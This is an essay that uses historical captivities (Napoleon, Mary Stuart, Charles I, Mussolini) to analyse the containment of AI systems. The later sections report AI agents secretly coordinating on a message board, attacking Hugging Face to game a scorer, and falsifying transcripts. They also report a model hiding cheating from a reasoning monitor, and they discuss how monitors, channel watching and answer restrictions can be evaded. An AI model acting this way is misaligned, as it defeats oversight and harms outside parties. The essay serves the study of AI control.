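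The next naval surgeon to treat Napoleon got into trouble much faster. John Stokoe visited Longwood for a few days in January 1819 and gave General Bertrand, the head of the household, written reports on Napoleon's health, four by O'Meara's count. Lowe refused to let Stokoe live at Longwood, and a court martial dismissed him from the navy later that year. Napoleon had very little time to win Stokoe over, so part of the trouble probably lay in the post itself. The British had asked one person to be both the prisoner's doctor and the governor's informant, and the two roles conflicted. They could have given the reporting to someone who did not also need the patient's trust.

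Removing O'Meara also cost Lowe information. He installed an army doctor, James Verling, at Longwood, but Napoleon refused to see him.

### Why guards come to need their prisoners

The sociologist Gresham Sykes described a related process in *The Society of Captives* (1958), his study of a maximum-security prison in Trenton, New Jersey. The guards had almost total power on paper, but Sykes argued that it was hard to use in practice. The prisoners felt no duty to obey. Force was dangerous because the guards were badly outnumbered, and it was a clumsy way to get prisoners to work. Extra punishments made little difference to people who had already lost most of what they valued, and the prison had few rewards to offer.

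A guard's superiors judged him largely by how smoothly his cellblock ran, which depended on the prisoners' cooperation. He got it by overlooking minor offences. Sykes identified three ways this weakened a guard's authority, none of which required him to be corrupt. One was friendship, which grew out of spending all day with the prisoners. Another was reciprocity, where the guard ignored a breach of the rules and got a quiet shift in return. He could also lose authority by default, letting trusted prisoners take over small chores such as keeping records or handling keys until they effectively controlled those chores.

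Unlike Trenton, St Helena had more than two thousand soldiers and one principal prisoner. But inside Longwood a single British captain, the orderly officer, faced a household of several dozen people. He could do his daily check only if they helped him or at least did not hide Napoleon. In July 1818 Lowe gave the post to Lieutenant-Colonel Lyster, who quarrelled with O'Meara and then with Bertrand. Bertrand protested, and Lowe wrote to tell him that Lyster was leaving after nine days in the post. Lowe may have had other reasons for moving Lyster, but an officer who lived at Longwood could see that quarrelling with the household was bad for his career.

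### What a bribe has to overcome

A guard who cares only about money would accept a bribe if his expected gain were positive. Suppose someone offers him a sum *b*. With probability *q* his superiors catch him, and he loses the bribe and a further amount *L*, which covers his job, his pension and any punishment. His expected gain is (1 − *q*)*b* − *qL*.

Suppose a guard is offered a bribe (*b*) of 1,000 and, if caught, would forfeit it and lose a further 3,000 (*L*). If he has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, his expected gain is 800 minus 600, or 200, so he accepts. At 30 per cent it is 700 minus 900, or −200, so he refuses. He breaks even at *b*/(*b* + *L*), which here is 25 per cent. If his chance of being caught is just below that, a modest improvement in detection is enough to make him refuse.

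Requiring two guards to cooperate has a similar effect. Suppose each independently has a 20 per cent chance of giving himself away, and that if one is caught, both are. The chance that both get away with it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. Each now expects to lose 440 (640 minus 1,080), even though each still receives the full 1,000. If the guards are close friends who cover for each other, much of this benefit disappears.

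According to Montholon, a ship's captain asked in 1820 for a million francs, about £40,000, to bribe one helper on St Helena. The East India Company's paymaster held one of its two best-paid posts on the island and earned £1,400 a year, according to Chaplin, so the bribe was worth more than 28 years of his salary. Even with a 90 per cent chance of being caught, a guard who took it would come out ahead on average unless he stood to lose more than about 111,000 francs, or roughly £4,400, if caught. An officer might value his career and his life at more than that, but Lowe could not have relied on it.

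However, the money was payable only after Napoleon reached America. This protected Napoleon from a swindler but made the offer much less tempting, because the helper would get nothing if the escape failed at sea or Napoleon broke his word. If the helper thought he had a 5 per cent chance of ever seeing the money, the offer was worth only 50,000 francs to him before counting the risk of punishment. With the same 90 per cent chance of being caught, and a further loss of 111,000 francs if he was, he would expect to end up about 50,000 francs worse off.

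Smaller bribes worked. Selin writes that Napoleon and his companions paid British officers and others to carry letters to Europe. Going by the formula, this was probably because someone carrying a letter was less likely to be noticed than someone helping Napoleon down a cliff, and faced a smaller penalty.

But the calculation leaves out people who help because they want to. At Strasbourg in 1836, the colonel of the artillery regiment tried to talk Louis-Napoleon out of the uprising but then promised to join it. Louis-Napoleon offered him a paper securing 10,000 francs a year for each of his two children if he died. The colonel tore it up and said, "I give, but do not sell, my blood," according to *Louis Napoleon's Early Career*.

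One could add a term *v* for the value that a guard places on the prisoner's freedom. A guard would then help without a bribe whenever *v* is greater than *qL*. For a loyal guard *v* is negative, and he refuses bribes he would take under the original formula. A captor can estimate a salary or a fine but has no good way to measure *v*, which can also change during the guard's service. Willie Douglas, for example, presumably did not start out hoping to free Mary. Severe penalties may even make things worse if other guards come to pity the person punished.

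### Changing the guard

One response to both friendship and bribery is to keep replacing the guards before the prisoner can win them over. The British did this often on St Helena, though it is unclear how much was planned for that purpose, since armies and navies move people around anyway. Chaplin lists six orderly officers at Longwood in less than five and a half years.

| Orderly officer | Unit | Period at Longwood |
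|---|---|---|
| Captain Poppleton | 53rd Regiment | December 1815 to July 1817 |
| Captain Blakeney | 66th Regiment | July 1817 to July 1818, and again until September 1818 |
| Lieutenant-Colonel Lyster | Inspector of coasts and volunteers | Nine days in July 1818 |
| Captain Nicholls | 66th Regiment | September 1818 to February 1820 |
| Captain Lutyens | 20th Regiment | February 1820 to April 1821 |
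| Captain Crokat | 20th Regiment | From 15 April 1821 until the day after Napoleon's death |

Admirals Cockburn, Malcolm, Plampin and Lambert commanded the naval station in turn. The 53rd, 66th and 20th infantry regiments successively supplied officers for Longwood. A prisoner who had spent a year making friends in one regiment would have had to start again with the next.

Lowe sometimes reacted quickly to small signs of friendliness. In April 1821 Napoleon gave some books to the officers of the 20th Regiment. Lutyens accepted them on the officers' behalf, but Lowe objected because the books carried the imperial title, and Lutyens gave up his post. The gift may have been only a dying man's courtesy. Lowe's reaction looks petty, though O'Meara's case had given him some reason to worry about where small friendly gestures could lead.

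Rotation has drawbacks. An officer who has watched a prisoner for a year knows when he gets up, how he walks and how he acts when annoyed, so he may notice a change that a newcomer would miss. A newcomer is also easier to fool with a disguise or a dummy in the prisoner's bed. Handovers can also leave gaps. If Chaplin's dates are right, the station had no admiral for sixteen days in 1817, because Malcolm sailed on 4 July and Plampin did not arrive until the 20th.

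The British made up for some of this by keeping a few people in place and writing nearly everything down. Lowe stayed to the end, and his papers on the captivity fill some ninety volumes, so a new officer could in principle read what his predecessors had seen. The British ended up with roughly a sensible arrangement, in which the people who had daily contact with Napoleon were replaced over time while experienced staff stayed at a distance and compared their reports.

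### Staff and models as guards

The human guards of an AI system are the employees who could copy its weights, change its settings or turn off its monitoring. Other AI models increasingly do some of the guarding too.

The best-known case of an employee taking an AI's side is that of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose work included testing the chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory and hateful language. Over months of conversation, he came to believe that LaMDA was a person. His managers rejected the idea. He looked for a lawyer to represent LaMDA and, in June 2022, published some of its conversations. Google put him on leave and dismissed him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules.

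Like O'Meara, Lemoine began by examining his subject for his employer and ended up as the subject's public advocate. No one had bribed him, and the prospect of losing his job did not stop him. LaMDA was weak by 2026 standards, and there is no evidence that it planned to win him over, so an AI system may gain a human ally without trying to. The damage was slight, since Lemoine released text rather than weights, and Google went on running LaMDA as before.

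In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Earlier that year, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI reported on a four-week trial with nearly a thousand participants. Those who chose to spend more time with the chatbot also reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it, though lonely people may have used it more.

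These figures describe customers, some of whom have since campaigned publicly to keep a favourite model. Staff may be less prone to attachment because they see a model's faults all day, or more prone because they spend so long with it. If the 0.15 per cent rate applied to a company with a thousand trusted employees, it would mean one or two people. Most such people would never do anything improper, but Mary, Queen of Scots escaped from Lochleven with the help of two people, George and Willie Douglas.

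Ordinary greed and ambition are better documented at AI companies. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Prosecutors said he had been setting up his own company in China, and that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make him appear to be at work there. The colleague may not have known about the theft, and may have seen scanning the badge as a small favour, like those Sykes saw guards do for prisoners.

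Ding took information for himself, but someone trying to free a model could use the same access. When Anthropic, one of the more cautious developers, introduced stricter security in May 2025, it required more than one person to authorise access to its models' weights, a version of the two-guard rule. It also said that the new standard did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, including some employees who could obtain access to the systems that handle the weights. Companies may have improved their defences against insiders since then.

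Inattention is a problem for people who supervise AI agents. Programming agents often ask permission before taking a risky step, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent approved 93 per cent of such requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. But someone who says yes that often may soon stop reading the requests, as the sentries at Ham stopped looking at workmen. Anthropic responded by letting another model make some of these decisions.

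A model used as a monitor does not get bored at the end of a shift. It also need not form a bond with the system it watches, because a developer can start a fresh instance for every check, with no memory of earlier ones. This is an extreme form of guard rotation, and it has the same drawback, since each new monitor starts without information about what is normal for this system. The developer can give it a log of past behaviour, much as a new officer could read Lowe's papers, but the watched system will have written part of that log.

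Bribery is harder to translate to AI because a monitor model has no salary or pension to lose. *L* therefore has no obvious counterpart, and the usual deterrents may do nothing. How the monitor tends to judge, the counterpart of *v*, matters more. In experiments, models acting as judges often rate their own writing more favourably than comparable text from other sources, though the effect varies, and favouring one's own writing is not the same as covering up serious misconduct.

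Developers can partly test a monitor's reliability before they depend on it by showing it staged violations and counting how many it reports. General Marchand could not have tested the Fifth Regiment this way before it met Napoleon at Laffrey. But a monitor that recognises a violation as staged may behave differently when the violation is real.

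## What the captive can learn and say

A captor who has locked up a deposed ruler still has to decide whether to let him send and receive letters. Captors usually have some reason to allow it. They may need him for negotiations, and they can learn from his letters who his friends are.

Captors have broadly three policies for a prisoner's letters and visitors, and Elizabeth I's government tried all three on Mary Stuart. Under an *open* policy, both sides know that the captor reads the letters. This takes little effort and causes few quarrels, but the captive chooses his words for the censor. A *closed* policy stops letters and visitors. It prevents plots that need the captive's agreement, but the captor learns nothing from the silence, and people outside may wonder whether the prisoner is alive. Under a *secretly watched* policy, the captor reads everything sent by a route the captive believes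 is private. This can reveal a conspiracy from the inside, but only if the captor lets dangerous messages through.

### Mary Stuart's two posts

After losing the battle of Langside in May 1568, Mary crossed into England to ask Elizabeth for help. Many Catholics thought Mary was the rightful queen of England, so Elizabeth kept her in custody, mostly under the Earl of Shrewsbury at Sheffield and his other houses. Sir Francis Walsingham, Elizabeth's secretary and spymaster, supervised Mary's official mail. Mary used it for routine business, such as her property in France, and told the French ambassador that she put nothing in it she would mind her worst enemies reading.

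Mary sent her private letters in cipher through the French embassy in London. Historians knew about this route but thought most of the letters were lost. In 2023 George Lasry, Norbert Biermann and Satoshi Tomokiyo, who study old ciphers, published their decipherment of 57 letters from 1578 to 1584, nearly all from her to the ambassador, Michel de Castelnau. The letters had been in the French national library among Italian papers from earlier in the century, and almost none had a readable date or name.

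The cipher used 219 different symbols. Common letters of the alphabet had several symbols each, so that a codebreaker could not identify them simply by counting, and other symbols stood for whole words, names or months. The three men copied out more than 150,000 symbols, used a computer to find that the language was French, and then worked out the rest partly by hand. Seven of the deciphered letters matched plain copies in British archives, which confirmed the solution. Somebody in the embassy had leaked those copies to Walsingham.

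The letters show how careful Mary was. Her household tested a new courier with trivial messages before trusting him with important ones. She advised Castelnau not to let the couriers know one another. Once she asked him to hold back a letter until one of her visitors had reached Calais, so that the visitor would seem to have carried it.

Mary also considered how Walsingham would read her official letters. In May 1578 she wanted to reassure him of her good intentions, but she thought he was clever enough to distrust a letter that was too agreeable, so she planned to include a rebuttal of his accusations. Anyone judging Mary by her official letters would have seen what she wanted them to see, and even the complaints were partly for effect.

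The secret letters had gaps too. Some date from the months of the Throckmorton plot, a 1583 Catholic conspiracy to depose Elizabeth, and they name Francis Throckmorton as a trusted courier. But they contain no details of the plot. A government that had broken the cipher would have learned who Mary's friends were but might still have missed what they were planning.

Walsingham had a source inside the embassy from the middle of 1583. After Throckmorton's arrest that November, Mary guessed there was a spy, and Castelnau assured her that only three people there knew of the correspondence. He vouched for one of them, a clerk named Laurent Feron, because Feron did all his writing in Castelnau's presence. The historian John Bossy has since identified Feron as the probable spy.

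### The beer barrels

The government then stopped Mary's private letters. In April 1585 it put her in the custody of Sir Amias Paulet, who took precautions even against coachmen and laundresses. This made plotting very difficult for her, but it also meant that Walsingham had no private letters of hers to read.

In January 1586 a local brewer brought Mary a note from Gilbert Gifford, a Catholic recommended by Thomas Morgan, her trusted agent in Paris. From then on her letters travelled in a beer barrel. Gifford was working for Walsingham. According to the British Library, Walsingham's codebreaker Thomas Phelippes opened, deciphered and resealed the letters before sending them on.

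The old test for couriers, sending a trivial letter first, could not have exposed this arrangement. It would catch a courier who lost or kept letters, but the letters Gifford carried arrived. Mary had also gone months without private news, which must have made her more willing to trust the new route.

Walsingham had to use what he read sparingly. Suppose a captive thinks there is a one in ten chance that her captor is reading a channel, and that a suspicious arrest is four times as likely if he is. The odds start at 1 to 9, and each arrest multiplies them by four. She should put the chance at about 31 per cent after one arrest, 64 per cent after two and 88 per cent after three. These numbers are invented, but they show why a captor can act on a secret source only once or twice before a sensible captive stops using the channel or starts filling it with lies.

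Walsingham therefore waited. In July Anthony Babington, a young Catholic gentleman, wrote to Mary about a plan to free her and kill Elizabeth. Mary replied on 17 July, against her secretaries' advice. Phelippes forged a postscript to her letter in the same cipher, asking for the names of the six gentlemen who were to kill Elizabeth.

Forging the postscript was risky. Its odd request might have warned Babington, and the forgery gave Mary's defenders a reason to doubt the rest of the letter. The prosecutors did not use the postscript at her trial. They had other support for the main text, because Babington and both of Mary's secretaries had attested to the letter while in custody. Pollen's *Mary Stuart and the Babington Plot*, a collection of documents, includes their attestations.

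Walsingham also risked Elizabeth's life. He left the conspirators at large for more than two weeks after Mary's reply, and any of them might have killed Elizabeth in that time, despite the evidence he had collected. The government caught them in August, tried Mary in October and beheaded her in February 1587.

### The charge of entrapment

At her trial, Mary suggested that Walsingham had plotted against her life and could easily have forged her ciphers. He answered that he had done nothing unworthy of an honest man. Tudor Times' *Francis Walsingham* accepts that some of his actions might count as entrapment, but points out that the plotters did not have to get involved and that Mary was free to reject the idea of killing Elizabeth.

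That is a fair answer to anyone who says Mary was innocent, but it doesn't settle whether she would have joined a plot if Walsingham had left her alone. His side had cut off her other routes, offered her one, and waited. On 6 July, eleven days before her reply, her son James VI of Scotland had made an alliance with England that ended her hopes of sharing his throne. But Catholics had plotted on her behalf since at least 1571, and Throckmorton had carried her letters, so Walsingham probably gave her the opportunity to join a plot but not the wish to.

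How much it matters that a captor staged an opportunity to escape depends on what the captor wants to find out. A staged opportunity is good evidence of what a captive will do when a way out appears, which is what a jailer needs to know. A judge deciding on a death sentence should care much more about who created the opportunity. AI developers who set "honey pots" for their systems are mostly in the jailer's position.

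### A treaty signed in custody

Charles I's captors made nearly the opposite mistake. They let him hold talks and did not find out what he was agreeing to.

Charles had lost the first English civil war by the summer of 1646. In November 1647 he escaped from loose custody at Hampton Court and ended up on the Isle of Wight, where he hoped the governor, Colonel Robert Hammond, would be sympathetic. Hammond was polite, but he told Parliament where the king was and held him at Carisbrooke Castle.

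Parliament could not simply silence Charles, because it still wanted him to consent to a settlement. On 24 December its commissioners brought him four bills that would have removed most of his power, and gave him four days to answer. Scottish commissioners arrived on Christmas Day with a good official reason to visit, which was to deliver a protest against the bills. Jones's *The Secret Treaty of Newport* describes Charles meeting the Scots in his room, without even his closest advisers, while the guards outside went about their routine.

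In *The Engagement between the King and the Scots*, which they signed on the 26th, Charles promised to establish the Presbyterian form of Protestantism in England for three years. The Scots would first try to get him to London for talks by peaceful means. If Parliament refused, "an army shall be sent from Scotland into England" to restore him to his government. Charles had no obligations under the agreement until Scotland declared for him.

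The Scots feared being searched as they left, but nobody searched them. Charles's copy stayed in his writing desk for some weeks. By the time Hammond became suspicious and looked there, the king's friends had smuggled it out. A royalist agent buried it in a garden in a lead case. Jones blames Hammond, who had almost complete discretion and believed Charles sincerely wanted an agreement with Parliament. A more suspicious officer would probably have put someone in the room.

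In January 1648, after a small rising on the island, Hammond confined Charles to the castle and banned private conversations and letters. According to English Heritage's *Charles I*, he also cut the household to thirty people. These restrictions came after the agreement had left the island.

Royalists still smuggled ciphered letters in and out, usually through servants, but this channel leaked badly. Some of the go-betweens were almost certainly double agents, and the astrologer William Lilly, whom Charles consulted about his prospects, probably passed plans to Parliament. Parliament's committee knew by mid-April of a scheme to get the king out through a window, and two of his supporters warned him that it knew. He went ahead anyway at the end of May. In one account, Hammond walked in while Charles was sawing at the bar and said he had come to take his leave, since he heard the king was going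 away. In another, Charles saw extra sentries below the window and stayed put. Charles had kept using a channel he had reason to distrust, presumably because he had no other. A captive may therefore keep using a watched channel that he partly distrusts if the captor has closed all the others.

Parliament's spies were good at stopping escapes, but English Heritage attributes the king's fate to his political manoeuvres rather than his attempts to escape. Risings broke out in Wales, Kent and elsewhere that spring and summer. A Scottish army crossed into England on 8 July, and Parliament's forces defeated it at Preston in August. Parliament's supporters put the king on trial, and he was executed in January 1649.

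Charles did not direct this war. The risings were badly coordinated, he heard about them only afterwards, and many of the rebels would have had grievances without him. But the Scottish invasion rested on terms that only he could grant. If Hammond's men had searched the Scottish commissioners at the gate, Parliament would have had about six months' warning. Charles never escaped from Carisbrooke, but his confinement still failed in December 1647, when he agreed those terms with the commissioners without alerting the guards.

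### Letters from Longwood

The British rules on St Helena were nearly a closed policy. Letters to and from Napoleon's household had to pass unsealed through Lowe, the governor. Napoleon thought this insulting and wrote very little on those terms. His companions smuggled letters instead.

Lowe usually responded by removing the person responsible. In late November 1816 he arrested the Count de Las Cases, who had been writing down Napoleon's conversation for more than a year. The authorities had discovered that Las Cases had given a servant secret letters to carry to Europe, written on silk and sewn into the man's clothes. Lowe offered to let Las Cases return to Longwood on conditions, but he chose to leave the island. Some historians suspect that Las Cases had wanted to get caught.

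The weakness of removing members of Napoleon's household from St Helena was that they could then talk freely in Europe, where newspapers and publishers were eager to listen. Ministers had already learned this from a servant named Santini. They had ordered Lowe to reduce the household to save money, and Santini was one of four people he sent away in October 1816. Santini carried a protest against Napoleon's treatment off the island. It appeared in London as a pamphlet in 1817, and Lord Holland raised the matter in the House of Lords that March. The departure of O'Meara, the surgeon who changed sides, had a similar effect in 1818.

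Peter Hicks, a historian at the Fondation Napoléon, traced one of the secret texts in a 2021 article. In 1817 a gunner on a visiting ship brought a bust of Napoleon's young son, hoping for a reward. Lowe kept it for a while, presumably in case it contained a hidden message, then decided a solid object probably couldn't and offered it to the household at Longwood. O'Meara believed the chief of police, Sir Thomas Reade, had suggested smashing it and throwing the pieces into the sea, though Reade denied this.

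The bust moved Napoleon, and he also saw how to use the delay. On 29 June a ship's captain named Johnson spoke to him on the veranda steps and afterwards said he would tell the British newspapers the whole story. In July, according to General Bertrand's diary, Napoleon dictated the first "letter by a storeship captain". Ten such letters appeared in English in October 1818 as a 150-page pamphlet, about a month after O'Meara landed at Plymouth. Hicks suggests that Johnson partly inspired the text, that Napoleon dictated it, and that O'Meara carried it home and may have written some of it.

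The pamphlet seems to have attracted little attention, but some of its anecdotes, about Napoleon's kindness to British prisoners of war, reappeared in O'Meara's book of 1822 and in Las Cases's *Mémorial de Sainte-Hélène* of 1823, in an entry dated November 1816. Hicks notes that they are missing from Las Cases's manuscript. Las Cases even referred to the pamphlet as though it were a separate source. A reader in the 1820s would have thought that several witnesses agreed, when at least some of the testimony came from Napoleon.

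British officials had seized Las Cases's journal and kept it until Napoleon was dead. When Las Cases published the *Mémorial*, it became one of the best-selling books of the century. It presented Napoleon as a friend of liberty whom the kings of Europe had forced into war, and as a patient victim of a petty jailer. Much of the material for the second portrayal came from Lowe's quarrels over titles, books and parcels.

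Louis-Napoleon made good use of this legend. On 10 December 1848 he won France's presidential election with about 74 per cent of the vote, and four years later he made himself emperor. The memoirs don't fully explain his success, since the legend was already in print when his coup attempts of 1836 and 1840 collapsed within hours. By 1848 every adult man had the vote, a workers' rising in Paris had frightened property owners, and his was the only surname on the list that many peasants knew. Many of them could not read and would have got their idea of Napoleon from songs, cheap prints and old soldiers.

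Napoleon never escaped from St Helena, but what he said to his companions there helped another Bonaparte take the French throne a generation later. British ministers had spent a fortune to keep a Bonaparte off that throne. They could probably have stopped his words from spreading only by keeping every companion on the island for life or by allowing him none.

### A voice without the prisoner

Imran Khan's supporters have managed with much less than Napoleon's, who needed somebody to carry his words off the island. Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, has been in prison since August 2023. That December, his party played a speech of about four minutes at an online rally, using a computer-generated voice based on recordings of his own. The party said the words came from notes he had passed to his lawyers. It released another such speech in February 2024, claiming victory in the general election.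 Candidates backed by the party had won more seats than any other group, though its rivals formed the government.

Even if a jailer stops a prisoner from recording a speech, supporters can make one in his voice. This weakens the closed policy, because isolating the prisoner no longer keeps his voice off people's phones. The prisoner benefits, but listeners cannot tell how much of the speech is his, and if his notes stop coming, his party can go on speaking for him without his approval.

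Keeping a captive silent also carries risks for the government. In November 2025, after the authorities had refused visits for several weeks, rumours spread that Khan was dead. They subsided after one of his sisters saw him on 2 December.

The argument over Imran Khan's isolation continued in 2026. *Adiala Jail denies Imran Khan, Bushra Bibi solitary confinement* (Chaudhry, 2026) reported in August that the prison superintendent had denied holding Khan and his wife in solitary confinement. On 1 September the Islamabad High Court told the prison to keep them out of solitary confinement and to report back within fifteen days (Mahmood, 2026, *IHC directs Adiala jail authorities to keep Imran, Bushra Bibi out of solitary confinement*). Khan was still in Adiala Jail, in Rawalpindi, on 5 December 2026, when Daily Pakistan's *Imran Khan gets Blood Pressure, Cholesterol and Eye Check-Ups at Adiala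 Jail* (2026) reported a visit by government doctors.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but many found a place where they could leave messages for other agents and used it as a noticeboard.

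*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents divided work among themselves, and one handed out hundreds of assignments.

Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They looked for a way to pass anyway, and believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had reached their answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort gained the agents nothing.

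These agents got around their limits because the limits kept them from getting a score. Nobody at OpenAI would have found anything like a deposed king's ambition in them, which suggests that a captor should not wait for signs of such ambition.

The messages changed what individual agents did. One agent recognised that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, and paused. Another then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as permission. Others read the board, judged the attack unethical and refused to join. Copies of the same model can evidently help one another, though they don't always.

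OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. According to its own account, an agent left a note for others during training on 12 May, and an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that another team found evidence of the board on 27 June. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused an outage. Staff opened a security incident the next day and rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board. But the leaders handling the outage did not know that the board existed, or what it meant. They restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

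This case is closer to Carisbrooke than to the beer barrels. Some people had seen the evidence, but it did not reach anyone who both understood it and could stop the tests. OpenAI already had monitors that check an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It later tried them on the records and, by its own estimate in hindsight, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

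The outside investigators could check only part of this. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and a later intrusion into its own systems. It could also remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where noted. They got the fullest set of records only on their last visit. Jackson and Ford add that the investigators had no access to the unreleased model behind 95 per cent of the agents.

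Wijk and colleagues also had too much to read, about 1,300 very long transcripts, and handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Jackson and Ford point out that the investigators relied on one of the models that had taken part. The European commissioners on St Helena similarly had to take Lowe's word that Napoleon was in his house. The METR and Redwood team saw a great deal of original evidence and credited OpenAI with sharing it, but the company under examination still decided what they could look at.

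### A prisoner kept for his words

Paulet could stop Mary's letters for months and lose only information. An AI developer keeps its system for the output, so it cannot cut that output off in the same way. Among the captive rulers, Charles I is the closest parallel to such a system. Parliament wanted his signature, so it had to let people bring him documents, and he used the same visitors for a different one.

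Isolating the agents from one another is easier to defend, but it too has a drawback, because agents can do more in teams. OpenAI trains some of its agents to divide up work and report to each other for that reason, and it believes the unauthorised messages grew out of this training.

The remaining option is to read what the systems write. Mary's surviving secret letters come to about 50,000 words over six years, few enough for Phelippes to handle comfortably. The agents' board carried more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, roughly ten a minute. Only another machine can keep up with that, and it has to be running while the agents post.

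A monitored system may also tailor what it writes to whoever will read it, as Mary did in her official post. The agents in July expected someone to inspect their transcripts and looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification, all of it on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. A developer who punishes what it reads in a model's reasoning may also lose it as a source of information. In 2025 OpenAI researchers trained a model not to mention cheating in its reasoning, and when the training pressure was heavy, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Walsingham risked losing his source in the same way if he made arrests. He needed to fool one suspicious woman for six months, whereas developers publish accounts of how they monitor their models, and later models may learn from those accounts.

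A developer could instead restrict the form of the answers. A single yes or no can carry only one of two messages, but twenty of them can carry any of about a million (2 to the power of 20), and a page of ordinary prose can carry vastly more. Shorter and more rigid answers therefore leave less room for hidden messages, though they are also less useful. But the length of an answer is a poor guide to the harm it can do. The Scots wrote out their terms at length and needed only Charles's agreement. His signature was dangerous because an army in another country was waiting for it.

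## Help from outside

Charles I's allies in Scotland offered him an army. Other captives' allies have supplied transport, money or a refuge, and a few captives had followers ready to put them back in power. A captive may have only some of these. Mary Stuart rode away from Lochleven on her friends' horses and had an army within days, but it lost, and she fled to England, where Elizabeth I imprisoned her. Napoleon left Elba with his own ships and soldiers and needed only a country that would take him back. Benito Mussolini's rescuers in 1943 gave him nearly all of these kinds of help, but he still lacked a following.

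### The hotel on the Gran Sasso

Mussolini had governed Italy since 1922. On 25 July 1943, after Allied troops had landed in Sicily and senior Fascists had voted against Mussolini, King Victor Emmanuel III dismissed him. The carabinieri, Italy's military police, arrested him outside the king's villa and drove him away in an ambulance. The new head of government, Marshal Pietro Badoglio, publicly kept up the alliance with Germany while secretly negotiating with the Allies. Adolf Hitler ordered Kurt Student, a paratroop general, to rescue Mussolini.

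Tatarelli, Riscaldati and Severino (2023), in *Speciale 25 luglio 1943*, a special issue of an Italian defence magazine, trace the prisoner's moves over the next seven weeks. His escort first tried to leave him on the island of Ventotene, but found a German garrison there and landed him on Ponza instead. Ponza was full of political prisoners from his time in power, including a man who had tried to kill him, and one of them recorded his arrival in a diary the same day. On 7 August a destroyer took him to La Maddalena, off Sardinia, but there were German sailors there too.

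Two officers then chose a villa near Perugia. On the way back their car ran off the road and crashed, killing one and badly injuring the other. They had told nobody which villa it was, so Badoglio's men had to find somewhere else. On 2 September they put Mussolini in a hotel at Campo Imperatore, about 2,100 metres up the Gran Sasso massif, at the top of a cable car line.

The precautions there helped to give him away. Officials removed the hotel's guests, some of whom were convalescent German soldiers. About 250 Italian troops moved into the area, and a roadblock appeared below the cable car. On 7 September the Gestapo, Germany's secret police, intercepted a coded message to Rome from Giuseppe Gueli, the police inspector in charge, reporting that the security measures on the Gran Sasso were complete. An aerial photograph the next day showed armed men around the hotel. Badoglio's government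 had tried both to keep the location secret, which called for few guards, and to prepare for a raid, which called for many.

### Why the guards did not fire

Italy's surrender became public on 8 September, and German forces began disarming the Italian army. The king and much of the government fled Rome the next day. Gueli had assured Badoglio that the hotel was impregnable, but he could now hardly reach the government he was holding it for.

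Gueli had standing orders not to let rescuers take Mussolini alive. Carmine Senise, the chief of police, reportedly confirmed them by telephone on 10 September, two days before the raid. At half past one on 12 September, Gueli heard a telegram from Senise read over the telephone, recommending "maximum prudence". Alberto Faiola, the carabinieri lieutenant at the hotel, wrote in 1945 that Gueli had explained this as an agreed code for handing Mussolini over. Osvaldo Antichi, the warrant officer who stayed closest to the prisoner, said that the local prefect had already told them on the 10th, the same day as Senise's reported confirmation, that the old orders no longer applied.

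These witnesses had reasons to slant their accounts. Gueli described the telegram in a letter to Mussolini, who was by then back in power, and Faiola was reporting to his own headquarters. But Senise gave his reasons in his memoirs. He expected the Germans to massacre the guards and take revenge on the country if Mussolini died, and he doubted that Mussolini's death would prevent a new Fascist government. He thought Italy would suffer less if the Germans restored Mussolini as their servant.

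The gliders landed at about half past two, while a column under Major Harald Mors was seizing the cable car station in the valley. Mors's men killed a forest guard and a carabiniere there. At the hotel the Germans pushed forward Fernando Soleti, an Italian police general they had brought as a hostage, and he shouted to the guards not to shoot. Mussolini shouted the same from his window. Gueli and Faiola ordered their men to hold their fire, and the Germans took the hotel within about ten minutes. German propaganda credited Otto Skorzeny, an SS officer who had helped to find Mussolini, but the paratroopers ran the operation and had only reluctantly let him join it.

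Soleti made it harder for the guards to shoot, but the telegram had arrived an hour earlier and probably mattered more. The guards also could not expect relief. When Ivan VI's guards killed him in 1764, they had a working government behind them, whereas anyone who shot Mussolini would have faced the Germans alone. Badoglio's government had prepared a last resort that depended on the government's survival, but the government had fled by the time the order was needed.

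Giulianova News' *Il patto sottobanco tra Badoglio e i tedeschi per liberare il Duce* (2015) presents the writer Vincenzo Di Michele's more dramatic claim that Badoglio's government secretly agreed to hand Mussolini over. The telegram is consistent with that claim, but equally consistent with a police chief trying to avoid a massacre. The two deaths in the valley are also hard to explain if both sides had arranged everything.

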